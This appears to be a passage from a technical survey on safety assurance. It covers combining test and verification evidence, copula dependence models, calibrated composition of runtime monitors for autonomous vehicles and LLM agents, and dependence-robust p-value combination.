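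Two lines of evidence support the claim that a system fails on at most one demand in a thousand. The first is 4,602 tests without a failure, and the second is a successful verification, a logical check of the program against its specification. The tests depend on the oracle that judges their results, and the verification depends on the specification. Littlewood and Wright make the worst-case assumptions that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that every program passes verification against a wrong specification.

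In their most favourable example, each line alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. Treating the lines as independent would overstate the benefit of combining them, because multiplying the separate doubts gives 0.014.

Even this improvement depends on an odd assumption in the example's input table, where the oracle is wrong 62% of the time when the specification is correct but only 29% of the time when it is incorrect. Littlewood and Wright give the covariance between the two as 0.075, but it is −0.075 in their table. Making it positive while keeping the same overall confidence in the specification and the oracle raises the combined doubt to 0.091. The second line then removes between a quarter and a third of the doubt, instead of nearly two thirds.

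In another example, the specification is correct with probability 0.8 and verification against a correct specification is infallible. The doubt is 0.00022 if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 0.098, over 400 times higher, if the oracle is always wrong in those cases. Both cases are compatible with the same overall confidence in the oracle. More testing would not reduce the 0.098, because the only unsafe systems left are ones whose oracle accepts everything.

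### Good results that lower confidence

A successful result can reduce confidence in the claim. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, an assessor starts with 99.6% confidence, sees 17,921 tests without a failure, and ends with 66.8%.

The assessor initially expects the system to meet the claim but fail about four times in 10,000 demands. At that rate, the tests should have produced about seven failures, but they reported none. The chance of this is below 1% with a correct oracle, whereas a wrong oracle would always report no failures. Either the system is better than expected or the oracle is missing failures, and the probability that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%. The assessor believes that a wrong oracle usually comes from a wrong specification, and that a system built to a wrong specification is probably very unreliable.

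A second line of evidence can have the same effect. Suppose the specification and the oracle are each correct with probability 0.8, and are always right or wrong together. With one set of inputs used by Littlewood and Wright, their formula gives a doubt of 0.088 after the tests alone and 0.104 after the tests and a successful verification. Half of all systems would fail verification against a correct specification, and none would fail against a wrong one. Passing verification therefore makes it more likely that the specification is wrong and that the oracle missed failures in the tests.

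Littlewood and Wright leave open whether real assessors' beliefs would ever produce these reversals. They call perfect correlation unbelievable, and they found the first example by numerical search. The reversals also arise partly from the assumption that faulty checks always pass, which was meant to be conservative but makes every pass more suspicious. A project can reduce the problem by seeding known faults into the software and confirming that the oracle reports them, which would make it less likely that a clean record is due to a faulty oracle.

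### Copulas and extreme failures

Many failures occur when a continuous quantity, such as a sensor error, exceeds a limit. A copula describes how two such quantities depend on each other, separately from their individual distributions. Replace each value by its rank between 0 and 1, so that an error ranked 0.99 is larger than the error on 99% of missions. If $U$ and $V$ are the ranks of two quantities, their copula is

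$$C(u,v) = P(U \le u,\; V \le v).$$

If the quantities have marginal distributions $F$ and $G$, their joint distribution is $H(x,y) = C(F(x), G(y))$, where $C$ is a copula. Ferson and colleagues list three simple copulas, which have already appeared in another form: $\min(u,v)$ for perfect dependence, $uv$ for independence and $\max(u+v-1,\,0)$ for opposite dependence. The first and last give the Fréchet bounds.

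Engineers often choose a standard copula and adjust it to match a measured correlation. However, copulas with the same correlation can give very different probabilities of joint failure. The Gaussian copula comes from a pair of correlated normal variables. Compare it with a mixture in which the two ranks are identical on half of missions and independent on the other half. In the table, both copulas have a rank correlation of 0.5, and each part fails when its rank is among the highest:

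| Each part fails with probability | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, Gaussian copula | Both fail, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.055 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 0.0051 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.00006 | 0.0005 |

In the mixture, if one part has failed, the other has also failed about half the time, however rare the failures are. Under the Gaussian copula, this chance drops from 34% to 14% and then 6% as failures become rarer. An engineer who chose the Gaussian copula when the mixture was correct would underestimate the probability of the rarest joint failures by a factor of eight. This mixture would be easy to spot in a plot of the ranks, because half the points would lie on a straight line. Copulas that differ only in the extremes are much harder to tell apart, because few missions produce extreme values.

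Even when two quantities are uncorrelated, the distribution of their sum can vary widely. Ferson and colleagues consider two uncorrelated quantities that each take the values 1 to 25 with equal probability. If they are independent, their sum is below 14 with probability 12.5%. If they are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, this probability can be anywhere from zero to about 40%.

The choice of copula can also make a risk estimate look more precise than the evidence allows. In one version of their tank example, Ferson and colleagues model the dependence between the pressure switch and the emergency shutdown with a named copula and a coefficient of 0.15. This puts the probability of a rupture between $3.499 \times 10^{-5}$ and $3.504 \times 10^{-5}$. If they leave that one dependence unspecified, the upper bound rises to $1.35 \times 10^{-4}$, nearly four times as high.

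### A confidence bound that misses the truth

More data will not correct a wrong copula. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this for a common procedure in which engineers fit a dependence model, calculate the probability that all parts work, and subtract a margin for sampling error to get a lower confidence bound. Let $R^*$ be the true probability that all parts work, and $R_F$ the value the fitted model would give with unlimited data. If the model is too optimistic,

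$$\Delta = R_F - R^* > 0.$$

The sampling margin shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of missions $n$ grows, but $\Delta$ stays the same. With enough missions, the margin becomes smaller than $\Delta$ and the bound usually lies above the true value. The probability that the bound is valid, called its coverage, tends to zero.

In their example, three parts each work with probability 0.6, and each pair works together with probability 0.465. A Gaussian copula fitted to these figures gives a probability of 0.392 that all three work. Another joint distribution with the same individual and pair probabilities gives only 0.330. The copula then understates the probability that all three fail, giving 0.204 instead of 0.265, which matters if the parts are redundant protections.

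Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated both distributions 200 times at each sample size and counted how often a nominal 95% bound was valid:

| Missions | Gaussian copula correct | Gaussian copula wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

The linear-programming certificate from the previous section was valid in all 1,600 simulations. An earlier version of the preprint reported a collapse in data drawn from the Gaussian copula itself, where the theorem does not apply. Bhardwaj and colleagues corrected this and reran the experiment with the second distribution.

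The theorem's conditions limit how often the collapse will matter:

- **The model must be too optimistic.** If $\Delta$ is negative, the bound becomes more reliable as data accumulate, though it remains lower than necessary.
- **The margin must cover only sampling error.** An engineer who also subtracts a fixed allowance at least as large as $\Delta$ avoids the collapse, but has to justify the size of that allowance.
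- **The error must be large relative to the sampling margin.** The simulated distribution is the worst one that matches the pair data. If $\Delta$ were 0.01 instead of 0.062, a similar loss of coverage would take about 38 times as many missions.

Engineers can detect the error only by looking at all three parts together. The Gaussian copula implies that exactly one part works on 18.5% of missions, whereas this never happens in the other distribution. If all three parts ran on the same missions, the engineers would probably notice the difference within twenty missions. They could then also count how often all three worked, so they would not need the copula. Teams that have tested the parts only in pairs are most at risk from this error, and they are also the most likely to want a model.

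### The case for explicit models

Bounds from failure counts do not account for causes such as a shared power supply. A Bayesian network can include the supply as a node, so an engineer can estimate the benefit of separate supplies before building anything. Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, also value the visual form of a network and the tools for exploring its consequences. A reviewer who doubts an arrow or a probability table entry can change it and see how the result changes.

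This kind of sensitivity analysis is useful even when the inputs are guesses. Littlewood and Wright derived a formula for the doubt with twelve adjustable inputs to study which inputs affect it most. An assessor who sees the doubt vary from 0.00022 to 0.098 as the link between specification and oracle errors changes knows to investigate that link before running more tests. For a safety decision, the assessor can use the highest doubt that any plausible set of inputs produces.

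Experts can also supply facts that failure records lack, for example that the program and the oracle were both derived from the same specification. They can judge whether such a link exists much more reliably than how strong it is. IEC had no data to calibrate its weights, and Bloomfield and Rushby invented theirs.

Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore let their software report the result of a fitted copula but never certify it. If the result is far above the certified lower bound, more joint measurements may be worth taking. It is reasonable to use the model to guide design and testing, and measured bounds to support the decision to accept the system.

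Sensitivity analysis changes the numbers in a network but does not test whether arrows are missing. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the system and the oracle are independent once the specification is known. If the same team writes both and misreads a correct specification, both will be wrong together. No change to the existing table entries can represent this mistake, so somebody has to think of it and add a node.

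## Composing calibrated monitors of verification assumptions

Bounds and dependence models give a safety case one figure before the system enters service. A monitor that outputs a probability can revise that figure during a mission, but a system with several such monitors needs a way to combine their outputs. At a conference in May 2022, Ruchkin and colleagues presented a framework for this called confidence composition. They tested it on the simulated underwater vehicle and hill-climbing car whose safety after a violation came up earlier. The framework has three steps:

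1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write a logical formula over those assumptions that is sufficient for safety.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that outputs the probability that the assumption holds, and calibrate it.
3. Combine the outputs with a composition function that suits the formula.

First, engineers divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes and try to verify each one. The boxes that pass define the region in which the safety proof applies. A single monitor usually cannot check whether the vehicle is in this region, so the engineers split this condition into assumptions that available monitors can check. Together, these assumptions must imply that the vehicle is in the region.

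The formula can leave out assumptions whose violation could not currently affect the vehicle, which avoids counting irrelevant doubts. In their earlier position paper on the pipeline mission, Ruchkin and colleagues reason that missed obstacles matter only while the detector reports no obstacle, and that false alarms and errors in the obstacle's distance matter only while it reports one. Their printed formula mistakenly swaps missed obstacles and false alarms.

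For the second step, the engineers need a set of monitor outputs and a record of whether the assumption held each time. They fit a curve that converts each raw output $m$ into a calibrated one:

$$m' = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(c\,\mathrm{LO}(m) + d)}, \qquad \mathrm{LO}(m) = \log\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

$\mathrm{LO}(m)$ is the log-odds of the output, and $c$ and $d$ are chosen to fit the data. This method is called Platt scaling.

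Calibration provides part of the joint distribution of assumptions and monitor outputs. The calibration data pair each monitor's output with the state of its assumption, so they already reflect any tendency of the monitor to fail when the assumption is violated. The dependence among the assumptions and among the monitors remains unknown.

The result also depends on how common violations were in the calibration data. Suppose a third of the calibration runs contain a violation, as with the stuck fins in the underwater simulations, and the calibrated monitor outputs 0.8 for a certain reading. If only 1% of real missions contain a violation, and the monitor responds to violations in the same way, the correct output for that reading is about 0.995. It is dangerous for violations to be more common in real missions than in the calibration data, because with these two rates reversed, the monitor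 would output 0.995 where 0.8 is correct.

### Three measures of calibration error

Ruchkin and colleagues measure how far a monitor's output $M$ is from the true probability that its assumption $A$ holds:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = E\big[\,|P(A \mid M) - M|\,\big]$$

$$\mathrm{MCE} = \max_p |P(A \mid M = p) - p|$$

$$\mathrm{CCE} = \max_p \big(p - P(A \mid M = p)\big)$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a monitor's confidence and the actual probability that the assumption holds, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest such gap. Ruchkin and colleagues introduced the conservative calibration error (CCE), which counts only overconfidence, because in a safety-critical system a false alarm is safer than a missed violation. A monitor is conservative if its CCE is zero or less.

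Suppose a monitor outputs 0.9 on 800 missions, and the assumption holds on 92% of them. It outputs 0.5 on the other 200, and the assumption holds on 40% of those. The ECE is $0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.036$, and the MCE and CCE are both 0.1. If the second rate were 60%, the ECE and MCE would be the same, but the CCE would be −0.02 and the monitor would be conservative.

A monitor can have no calibration error and still be useless. If an assumption holds on 90% of missions, a monitor that always outputs 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish the missions where the assumption holds from those where it fails. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

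### The conditions that replace the joint distribution

Write $M_C$ for the composed confidence. Computing its error exactly would require the joint distribution of all the assumptions and monitor outputs. For two assumptions, Ruchkin and colleagues instead use a limit on each monitor's calibration error and three conditions, where $\perp$ means "is independent of":

$$A_1 \perp A_2 \mid M_C, \qquad A_i \perp M_C \mid M_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(M_i \mid M_C) \le \mathrm{Var}(M_i).$$

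The condition $A_1 \perp A_2 \mid M_C$ means that the two assumptions are independent among cases with the same composed confidence. A common cause breaks this condition if the monitors do not detect it. For example, silt might cause both assumptions to be violated together while both monitors keep reporting 0.8. The cases with a composed confidence of 0.64 would then contain clusters in which both assumptions are violated.

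The condition $A_i \perp M_C \mid M_i$ means that each monitor's output contains everything the composed confidence could reveal about its assumption. A common cause breaks it when one monitor notices the cause and another does not. In this invented example, the assumptions are independent within each kind of water:

| Water | Share of missions | Monitor 1 output | First assumption holds | Monitor 2 output | Second assumption holds | Product of outputs | Both hold |
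|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.9 | 95% | 0.9 | 90% | 0.81 | 85.5% |
| Murky | 10% | 0.9 | 45% | 0.5 | 50% | 0.45 | 22.5% |

Both monitors are perfectly calibrated. Monitor 1 always outputs 0.9, and its assumption holds on 90% of missions. In murky water, however, the product of the monitors' outputs is twice the true probability that both assumptions hold. Over all missions, the product averages 0.774 and both assumptions hold 79.2% of the time, so the product would look conservative if only the averages were checked.

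The variance condition requires that a monitor's output have no more variance given the composed confidence than it has overall. Ruchkin and colleagues say that this is difficult to prove but always held in their experiments. A common cause can violate the condition by making the monitors erratic. Suppose both monitors output 0.9 in clear water, but in the 10% of missions with murky water, one outputs 1 and the other 0.3, and each is equally likely to be the higher one. When the composed confidence is 0.3, each output has a variance of 0.12, about seven times its overall variance.

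The condition can fail at particular values, but it always holds on average, because by the law of total variance the average variance within groups cannot exceed the overall variance. The ECE is also an average, so the framework's ECE bound for the product holds without this condition. The paper does not make this argument.

### Five composition functions

For two assumptions that must both hold, Ruchkin and colleagues compare five functions:

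| Function | Formula | Needs joint data |
|---|---|---|
| Product | $M_1 M_2$ | No |
| Weighted average | $w_1 M_1 + w_2 M_2$, with more weight on the less variable monitor | No |
| Power product | $(M_1 M_2)^2$ | No |
| Logistic regression | $1/(1 + e^{-w_0 - w_1 M_1 - w_2 M_2})$, with fitted weights | Yes |
| Sequential Bayes | Previous confidence times $P(M_1, M_2 \mid A_1 \cap A_2)/P(M_1, M_2)$ | Yes |

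With $n$ monitors, the power product raises the product to the power $n$. If the formula contains an "or", the inclusion–exclusion rule reduces it to conjunctions. For example, the probability that at least one of two assumptions holds is $M_1 + M_2$ minus the composed confidence that both hold.

The weighted average comes from a different problem, in which several monitors estimate the same quantity. If one monitor outputs 0.9 and the other 0.1, the probability that both assumptions hold should be at most 0.1, but an equally weighted average gives 0.5.

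In their earlier position paper, Ruchkin and colleagues rejected simple multiplication because the assumptions in a formula are not independent. They noted that assumptions about the same component are almost always correlated, and proposed using one probabilistic model per component to monitor them together. They also planned to represent dependence between monitors with correlations, odds ratios or copulas. The 2022 framework uses the product, with copulas left to future work.

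### When independence is conservative

Ruchkin and colleagues write that conditional independence "is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violations". When both assumptions must hold, this is the wrong way round. The following check is not in their paper. Consider 1,000 occasions on which two perfectly calibrated monitors each output 0.8, so that each assumption holds on 800 of them:

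| Violations of the two assumptions | Both assumptions hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 600 | 1,000 |
| Are independent | 640 | 960 |
| Always coincide | 800 | 800 |

The product gives an estimate of 640 occasions on which both assumptions hold. If a shared cause makes the violations coincide, this estimate is too low and therefore conservative.

The remark is correct when only one assumption has to hold, as with redundant sensors. Assuming independence then gives 960 safe occasions, but there are only 800 if the violations always coincide. The framework allows formulas that require only one assumption and formulas that require both, so it should be clear which kind the remark applies to. In the two case studies, both assumptions have to hold.

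The check also assumes that each monitor's output is correct on these particular occasions. In the example with clear and murky water, the product was too high in murky water because Monitor 1 missed the common cause.

### Error bounds for the product

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be limits on the two monitors' maximum calibration errors. Under the three conditions, Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the product's ECE is at most

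$$\max\Big[4e_1e_2,\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(M_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(M_2)} + e_1 + e_2 + e_1e_2\Big].$$

If both monitors are perfect and their outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1, this bound is only 0.01. The corresponding bound for the weighted average is never below 0.5, which makes it nearly useless.

Ruchkin and colleagues also bound how overconfident the product can be. They show, without using the variance condition, that if the composed confidence $x$ is larger than both errors, both assumptions hold with probability at least $(x - e_1)(x - e_2)$. When both errors are zero, this minimum is $x^2$, so the product could overstate the probability by up to $x - x^2$, which is 0.25 at $x = 0.5$. They conclude that low outputs of the product should not be trusted to be conservative and propose the power product as a safer alternative.

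The same premises give a much better bound. The derivation below is not in the paper. The published bound allows both monitors to average 0.5 on occasions when their product is 0.5, but this is impossible. If one outputs 0.5, the other must output 1. For perfect monitors, the second condition gives $P(A_i \mid M_C = x) = E[M_i \mid M_C = x]$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$E[M_1 \mid M_C = x]\;E[M_2 \mid M_C = x] \;\ge\; \Big(E\big[\sqrt{M_1 M_2} \mid M_C = x\big]\Big)^2 = x.$$

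The left-hand side is the probability that both assumptions hold, by the first condition. This probability is never below the composed confidence, so the product's CCE is at most 0 instead of 0.25.

With imperfect monitors, only their overconfidence matters. If their CCEs are at most $c_1$ and $c_2$, neither of them negative, the product's CCE is at most

$$c_1 + c_2 - c_1c_2.$$

For errors of 0.05 each, this is 0.0975, compared with the published bound of 0.30. Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz, extends the result to any number of monitors, provided the assumptions are mutually independent given the composed confidence. Ruchkin and colleagues leave bounds for three or more monitors to future work.

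The weak point is now the first condition, which can fail even when the two monitor-assumption pairs are independent. Suppose two perfectly calibrated monitors each output 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability, and each monitor and its assumption are independent of the other pair. A composed confidence of 0.32 means that one monitor output 0.4 and the other 0.8. Each assumption holds on 60% of these occasions, so under the first condition both would hold on 36%. They actually hold together on 32%, which matches the product of the two outputs.

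A more natural premise is that, for any pair of outputs $M_1$ and $M_2$, both assumptions hold with probability at least $M_1 M_2$. This makes the product conservative directly and covers full independence. Engineers would still have to defend the premise, since it is false in the murky-water example, where the product is 0.45 but both assumptions hold with probability 0.225.

### From assumptions to safety

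The composed confidence estimates the probability that the assumptions hold, but the safety case requires the probability that the vehicle stays safe. The verification guarantees safety when the assumptions hold, so the probability of safety is at least the probability that they hold. Ruchkin and colleagues use this to prove that the CCE measured against safety is no greater than the CCE measured against the assumptions.

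The corresponding result for the ECE needs violations to lead to accidents most of the time. Suppose a behaviour that the model does not cover is safe with probability at most $r_1$, and a behaviour that the model covers but the assumptions exclude is safe with probability at most $r_2$. If the composed confidence has an ECE of at most $e$ against the assumptions, its ECE against safety is at most

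$$r_1 + r_2 + e.$$

Their proof gives a tighter bound on the added error, which is at most the share of cases that stay safe despite a violation. The added error is therefore small if violations are rare or nearly always lead to accidents.

Both results rely on the list of assumptions being complete. If violating an unlisted condition can cause an accident, the composed confidence can be high while the vehicle is in danger.

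### The car and the underwater vehicle

The car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so its neural controller must first drive up the opposite slope to gain speed. The car counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. The first assumption is that its starting position and sensor noise lie in the region that passed verification. The second is that it behaves as the model predicts on the gentler of two possible hills.

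The first monitor draws many combinations of starting position and noise and adjusts their weights as readings arrive. It outputs the total weight of the combinations that satisfy the first assumption. The second monitor checks whether the model could have produced the last six readings. Ruchkin and colleagues collected 196,449 samples from 2,002 runs.

The underwater vehicle approaches the pipeline and has to make a sharp left turn. It counts as safe at a given moment if it stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. Its two monitors are similar to the car's. The 194 runs gave 3,880 samples, all from the first 20 seconds.

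Ruchkin and colleagues calibrated the monitors on a random half of the data, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. The table gives average results. The calibration errors are measured against the assumptions, and the AUC against safety:

| Function | Car: ECE | Car: CCE | Car: AUC | Underwater: ECE | Underwater: CCE | Underwater: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.087 | 0.207 | 0.784 | 0.109 | 0.196 | 0.821 |
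| Weighted average | 0.349 | 0.659 | 0.742 | 0.212 | 0.428 | 0.807 |
| Power product | 0.092 | 0.204 | 0.784 | 0.218 | −0.038 | 0.821 |
| Logistic regression | 0.049 | 0.108 | 0.764 | 0.070 | 0.155 | 0.829 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.285 | 0.679 | 0.760 | 0.141 | 0.270 | 0.917 |

Every composition function predicted safety better than either monitor alone. The better single monitor had an AUC of 0.699 for the car and 0.796 for the underwater vehicle.

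Logistic regression on joint data had the lowest ECE against the assumptions in both studies. The difference is clear for the car but less certain for the underwater vehicle, where the results varied more between splits. Against safety, the product and logistic regression both had an ECE of 0.129 for the car. For the underwater vehicle, the ECE was 0.107 for the product and 0.079 for logistic regression.

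Part of the advantage of joint data may come from correcting errors in the individual monitors rather than from learning the dependence. Logistic regression does both because it is fitted directly to whether both assumptions hold. Even after calibration, the car's second monitor had an ECE of 0.157 against its own assumption. Recalibrating the product on the same joint data would help separate the two effects.

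Sequential Bayes was best at ranking the underwater cases but was badly calibrated for the car. One likely reason is that it multiplies in new evidence at every time step although consecutive readings are very similar, so it counts almost the same evidence repeatedly and pushes the confidence towards an extreme. The car study has about 98 samples per run and the underwater study only 20, which would explain why the problem was worse for the car.

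### A failed attempt to make the product conservative

Ruchkin and colleagues then recalibrated the monitors, penalizing overconfidence four times as heavily as underconfidence. This worked for the underwater vehicle, where the product's CCE fell from 0.196 to −0.076, but its ECE rose from 0.109 to 0.287, so the composed confidence was often far too low.

For the car, the product's CCE barely changed, from 0.207 to 0.203, while its ECE rose from 0.087 to 0.102. The power product's CCE was little better, at 0.197. Ruchkin and colleagues traced the problem to the second monitor, whose outputs became more conservative on average, but less conservative at 0.9 or higher. Since the CCE is a maximum, one overconfident group of outputs is enough to keep it high.

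This result is consistent with the bound based on each monitor's overconfidence. After recalibration, the first monitor's CCE was −0.002 and the second's was 0.241, so the bound for the product is 0.241. Making the first monitor conservative could not compensate for the second's overconfidence.

Platt scaling may have contributed, because the second monitor outputs 1 whenever the model matches the readings. An output of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so a rising Platt curve leaves it at 1. Engineers could cap the output below 1, at a value the data support.

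Logistic regression became conservative for the car, with its CCE falling from 0.108 to −0.059, but its ECE nearly tripled to 0.144.

### Conditioning on the state of the system

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *ReSonAte*, combine monitor outputs with information about the weather and component faults. They start from a bow-tie diagram, which shows the threats that can lead to a loss of control, the accidents that may follow, and the barriers that can stop each step. If an event occurs at rate $R$ and $n$ barriers stand between it and the next event, the next event occurs at rate

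$$R(\text{next} \mid s) = R(\text{event} \mid s) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{barrier } i \text{ fails} \mid s),$$

where $s$ is the current state, including weather, faults and monitor outputs. In their simulated car, a camera-based controller should slow down for obstacles, and a radar-based emergency brake should act if it does not. The brake succeeds 83% of the time in light or no rain but only about 5% of the time in heavy rain.

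Using the current state accounts for the dependence that the recorded conditions cause, but the formula still assumes that the barriers are independent within each state and share no failure modes. An unusually shaped trailer might violate this assumption by confusing both the camera network and the radar. An accident requires every barrier on its path to fail, so any remaining positive dependence makes the estimated risk too low.

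Hartsell and colleagues make further independence assumptions to save data. The success of the camera-based controller depends on six yes-or-no fault detectors and one continuous monitor. The detectors alone have 64 combinations, and 300 simulations would give fewer than five per combination. The researchers therefore estimate the effect of each state variable separately. With $k$ variables, they combine the estimates for a barrier's success $b$ as

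$$P(b \mid s_1, \dots, s_k) = \frac{\prod_i P(b \mid s_i)}{P(b)^{k-1}}.$$

The formula assumes that the state variables are independent of one another, both overall and among the cases in which the barrier succeeds. If they are not, it can produce impossible results. For example, if a barrier works half the time overall and 80% of the time under each of two conditions, the formula gives a probability of 1.28 that it works when both conditions are present.

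In the published results for six test scenes, the estimated and observed collision figures differ by at most 0.29, with values ranging from about 0.4 to 2. This is good evidence that the estimates track changes in risk, but weaker evidence about rare accidents, because collisions were common in these simulations. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling would produce few failures in a more refined system.

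### The product and the bounds for language-model agents

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, compare the product with the Fréchet bounds on the same data. They estimate whether an agent built on a language model has completed its task. A second language model breaks the claim of success into smaller claims that should all be necessary, finds evidence for each in the record of the agent's actions, and gives each of the smallest claims a confidence. The method then multiplies these confidences. In one successful office task, the final confidence was only 0.58, although several individual claims had confidences between 0.93 and 0.96.

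The model Qwen-3.8 27B produced claims and confidences for 192 agent runs on office tasks and 187 on programming tasks, and the researchers applied three rules to the same sets. The table shows each rule's ECE against actual success:

| Rule | Office tasks | Programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound (one minus the sum of doubts) | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Upper bound (lowest single confidence) | 0.28 | 0.20 |

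The product was the best calibrated of the three rules. The lower bound, which is the safer rule, did almost as well on a score that rewards accepting correct work and heavily penalises confidently accepting failed work. It scored 0.06 to the product's 0.08 on the office tasks, and both scored 0.29 on the programming tasks. However, the lower bound gives no guarantee here, because the individual confidences are a language model's estimates.

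The product's accuracy also depends on which model supplies those estimates. In a separate test on 975 office-task runs, agents succeeded 39% of the time. The average confidence was also 0.39 with Qwen, but only 0.15 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Greater overlap between the claims could make the product too low, because the method would count the same doubt more than once. But the models that judged the claims found almost no difference in overlap on these tasks, so overlap probably explains little of the gap.

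The match with Qwen is therefore weak evidence that the claims were independent. Overconfident estimates for individual claims could offset the error from multiplying the probabilities of positively dependent claims. Testing this would require a record of whether each claim was true, but the benchmarks record only whether the whole task succeeded.

King and colleagues also describe a chain-rule version, which avoids the independence assumption by asking for the confidence in each claim given that the earlier ones are true. They kept the simpler method because the conditional questions are more complex, and errors in the answers could make the result depend on the order of the claims.

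## Combining the alarms of several monitors under unknown dependence

The product was well calibrated for King and colleagues, but this was not guaranteed. Engineers who need a guarantee can treat each monitor as a statistical test with a bounded error rate, instead of using it to estimate a probability. Some rules for combining tests keep the overall error rate bounded however the tests depend on each other.

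### Which error the test limits

A statistical test rejects a null hypothesis only if the data would be surprising were that hypothesis true. The p-value measures this surprise, with smaller values meaning more surprise. When the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is at most 0.05 with probability at most 0.05, and the same holds for every other threshold. A test that rejects whenever the p-value is at most $\alpha$ therefore rejects a true null hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ is called the test's level.

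For safety, the null hypothesis should be "the assumption is violated". The monitor keeps its alarm on until it can reject this hypothesis and clear the mission. The test's level $\alpha$ limits the probability of clearing a mission that contains a violation, so $P(F \mid V) \le \alpha$. As shown earlier, a bound on the monitor's overall failure rate guarantees no reduction in risk if it is at least as high as the violation rate. A test at level 0.05 removes at least 95% of the risk however rare violations are, because its level applies to missions with a violation.

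Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, build warning systems of this kind for drivers and for a robot that grasps objects. Conformal prediction compares a new case with past ones. Suppose a monitor scores how safe a situation looks, and engineers have its scores from $n$ runs with a violation. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of those runs that scored at least as high}}{n+1}.$$

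The p-value is valid if the new violation is exchangeable with the $n$ old ones, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ cases is equally likely. Injected faults may not satisfy this condition. The p-value cannot fall below $1/(n+1)$, so a level of 0.05 requires at least 19 runs with a violation, and a level of 0.001 requires at least 999. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) trained such a monitor on 50 unsafe simulated flights, and the monitor's measured miss rate stayed below the target.

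The guarantee holds on average over the sets of calibration runs that engineers might have collected. If a monitor clears only situations that look safer than all 19 runs in its set, its miss rate averages 5%, but 38% of such sets produce a monitor that misses more than 5% of violations. Showing with 95% confidence that a particular monitor misses at most 5% would require testing it on 59 violations without a miss.

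Many anomaly detectors test the opposite hypothesis, that conditions are normal, because normal data are easy to collect. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), for example, calibrates a robot's failure monitor on successful runs, which limits false alarms on those runs but not missed failures. A detector that ignored its input and sounded an alarm at random 5% of the time would have the same false-alarm guarantee and miss 95% of violations. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without knowing what the unusual inputs might look like, and warn that a large p-value is not evidence that conditions are normal.

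### Several monitors of one assumption

Suppose four monitors test whether the same assumption is violated, and their p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Fisher's method multiplies them to get $t = 2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, and then calculates how often four independent p-values would have a product this small:

$$t \sum_{i=0}^{3} \frac{(-\ln t)^i}{i!} \approx 0.00017.$$

Monitors that watch the same scene are rarely independent. If four monitors were copies of one another, Fisher's method at level 0.001 would clear 3.8% of violations, 38 times the stated limit of 0.1%.

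Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, give rules that need no assumption about dependence. For $K$ p-values, each of these is a valid combined p-value:

$$K \min_k p_k \;\;\text{(Bonferroni)}, \qquad \frac{2}{K}\sum_k p_k, \qquad e\,\Big(\prod_k p_k\Big)^{1/K}.$$

The plain average of the monitors' p-values is not a valid p-value. Suppose two monitors have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 during violations. The second p-value equals 0.1 minus the first when the first is below 0.1, and equals the first otherwise, so it is also spread evenly. The average is then exactly 0.05 on 10% of violations, but a valid p-value would be 0.05 or lower on at most 5% of them.

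Doubling the average of the monitors' p-values gives a valid p-value under any dependence. Let $q$ be the share of violations on which the average is at most $\epsilon$. On those violations, each p-value has a mean of at least $q/2$, because the lowest values it could take are spread evenly from 0 to $q$. The average of the p-values therefore also has a mean of at least $q/2$, and since it is at most $\epsilon$, $q \le 2\epsilon$. The same argument with logarithms gives a factor of $e$ for the geometric mean, since $\ln p$ has a mean of at least $\ln q - 1$ on those violations.

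The largest p-value is also a valid combination. The table compares the rules on three sets of p-values:

| Four p-values | Fisher (needs independence) | Bonferroni | Twice the mean | $e$ × geometric mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.00017 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.02 from every monitor | 0.00012 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.001, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.5 |

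In the second row, no rule that is valid under every form of dependence could give less than 0.02, because four copies of one monitor would produce the same p-values. Bonferroni does best when one monitor has strong evidence, and the averages do better when all have moderate evidence. Engineers have to choose the rule before they see the p-values, since picking the lowest result afterwards breaks the guarantee.

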